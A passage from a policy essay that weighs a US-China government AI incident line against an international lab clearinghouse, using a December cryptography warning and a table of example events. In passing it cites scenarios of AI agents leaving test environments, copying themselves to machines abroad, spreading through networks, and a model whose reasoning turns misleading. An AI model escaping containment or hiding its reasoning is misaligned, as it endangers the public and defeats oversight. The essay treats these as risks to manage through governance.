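Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political shocks seem especially likely to disrupt military ones. Using civilian agencies would help with the pattern of 2022 and 2023, but it would not obviously have helped in 1999 or 2001, when the line between the political leaders went unanswered. Their other remedy, regular exchanges between emergencies, looks stronger, because an official who speaks to the same person every month has less reason to wonder what a call means. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and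 Technology also support regular exchanges. They argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

China may also be more willing to answer a call on an AI line than it was in 1999 and 2001. It was the injured party then, and its leaders may have wanted time to decide on a response before hearing an American explanation. A warning about a loose AI agent would give the recipient information it needs at once, so it would hurt itself by refusing the call. That incentive doesn't help if the recipient thinks the caller is lying, which was the problem Haig's envoy had with Galtieri.

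### What a government line would miss

Few, if any, of the incidents of agent misbehavior that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 seem to meet Karson and Koh's threshold for an urgent notice, though engineers could still learn from many of them. The American and Chinese governments could set a lower threshold, but officials would then have to read many minor reports and could more easily miss the urgent ones.

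If the new dialogue does exchange good practice on testing models, governments will share some of the research findings that a clearinghouse would have shared, though these would mostly be findings that officials already had. Google's discovery that a penalty had leaked into a model's reasoning came from an internal training run, and American officials could have shared it only if Google had volunteered it.

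A government can pass on only what it knows. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a good domestic system for reporting AI incidents, though they think it would be a mistake to wait for one. The September agreement, for example, does not connect Beijing to the state office that receives California's reports.

Labs also have legal reasons to keep quiet, as the June order against Anthropic showed. An American lab that wouldn't tell the US government about a weak safeguard might still tell a clearinghouse that had no power over it.

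This advantage applies mainly to American labs. Chinese labs would probably consult their government first, so the clearinghouse would receive few Chinese reports that Beijing hadn't already seen. Members of Congress could then complain, with some justification, that American labs were telling Chinese competitors things they hid from the US government. The best answer is that the reports would contain lessons rather than secrets, and that the US government wouldn't see them without a clearinghouse either.

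### The December cryptography warning

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are a useful test of the channel because they were urgent, sensitive and real, and the warning came after the governments had agreed on it. The companies told the US government first. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum standards, and the companies made their joint statement three days later.

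The United States also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The warning went from two companies to their government, then to an ally, then to everyone else. No public evidence shows that Washington told Beijing in advance.

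The companies withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They did say that the threat to the public was not immediate, that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that they would finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. The vagueness caused financial harm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

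The government channel might not have covered this even if it had been working. No model had malfunctioned and nobody had come to harm, so it was not an incident by Karson and Koh's definition. It might count as a serious incident "involving its models" in Bessent's looser phrase. But American intelligence agencies could use such a weakness against Chinese systems, so Washington had a reason to say nothing, and Beijing would have had the same reason if a Chinese lab had found it first. Banks in both countries rely on encryption, so the two governments also have a reason to warn each other. The published evidence can't show which reason prevailed.

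A clearinghouse would have added little to the warning itself. The companies could publish the safe part of the message, "switch to the newer standards soon", without help, and sending the dangerous part to a dozen labs would have been reckless.

A clearinghouse might have helped in two narrower ways. First, it could have provided neutral confirmation. A Chinese bank has to take the word of two American companies and two allied governments, and it might suspect a scheme to push it toward American standards. Clearinghouse staff from other countries could have confirmed the result with the decryption challenge described earlier. But they would have needed to know which algorithm was weak, and that knowledge would have made them targets for intelligence services.

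The second is escrow. A match with a Chinese lab's deposit would show that the secret was spreading and that everyone should switch faster, but the lack of a match would be only weak evidence that it wasn't spreading. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 20% chance that a Chinese lab had found the weakness, and a 50% chance that such a lab would deposit its discovery. If no match appeared, its 20% estimate would fall only to 11%. The chance of a deposit is probably below 50%, because an engineer who deposited a way to break encryption with an escrow in Geneva could be punished under Chinese secrecy law.

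This case therefore gives little support to using a clearinghouse for warnings about the most dangerous capabilities. It more clearly shows how much a government channel would depend on each side's willingness to give up an advantage.

### Line, clearinghouse or both

If the governments relied on the line alone, they would have nothing new to negotiate and no foreign host to protect. Officials could also order people to act, which clearinghouse staff can't. The strongest objection to relying on the line is that real emergencies should be rare, so the people at each end would get little practice. Karson and Koh want routine traffic, but labs have reasons not to supply their governments with it.

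A clearinghouse alone would make sense if the September agreement came to nothing. Engineers would still get safety lessons, and a dispute over Taiwan or computer chips might do less damage to an exchange between companies than to one between governments. But in the most important case, where an AI agent gets into a Chinese power station's systems, the clearinghouse couldn't assure Beijing that it happened by accident, because it doesn't speak for Washington and normally hides the source of a report.

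Having both would let each do what it is suited to:

| Event | Government line | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is spreading through hospital networks in both countries | Immediate warning that names the lab | The lesson, months later |
| Criminals steal a powerful model | Immediate warning | How the thieves got in, once the lab has fixed it |
| An agent leaves its test environment and does no harm | Probably nothing | A report without the lab's name |
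| A training mistake makes a model's reasoning misleading | Nothing | A report without the lab's name |
| An unreleased model finds a weakness in common encryption | A warning, if the discoverer's government is willing | At most a sealed deposit |

The hardest problem with this division is handling a report sent to the wrong place. Suppose a lab tells the clearinghouse in confidence about an agent it believes it has contained, and an analyst realizes that the agent has copied itself to machines abroad. People may get hurt if she doesn't call a government, but if she does, other labs will learn that confidentiality has limits and will report less.

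Under a rule set in advance, NASA passes on pilots' accident and crime reports with names attached. The clearinghouse could adopt a milder rule. Its staff would tell the lab to notify its own government, and if the lab had not done so within, say, six hours, they would warn both governments themselves. They would describe the danger but leave out the lab's name unless nobody could stop the agent without it. Some labs would withhold their worst reports because of this rule, but that seems acceptable, since those labs might not have reported a spreading agent promptly anyway.

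The two arrangements should stay separate in other ways. The governments shouldn't run the clearinghouse or read its files, and its staff shouldn't depend on the line to reach members. But labs will need official permission to take part, and the new dialogue is the obvious place for the two governments to agree on it. Karson and Koh warn that China has demanded concessions for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms. Permission letters could invite the same bargaining, so the founders should ask for them separately from any deal on tariffs or chips.
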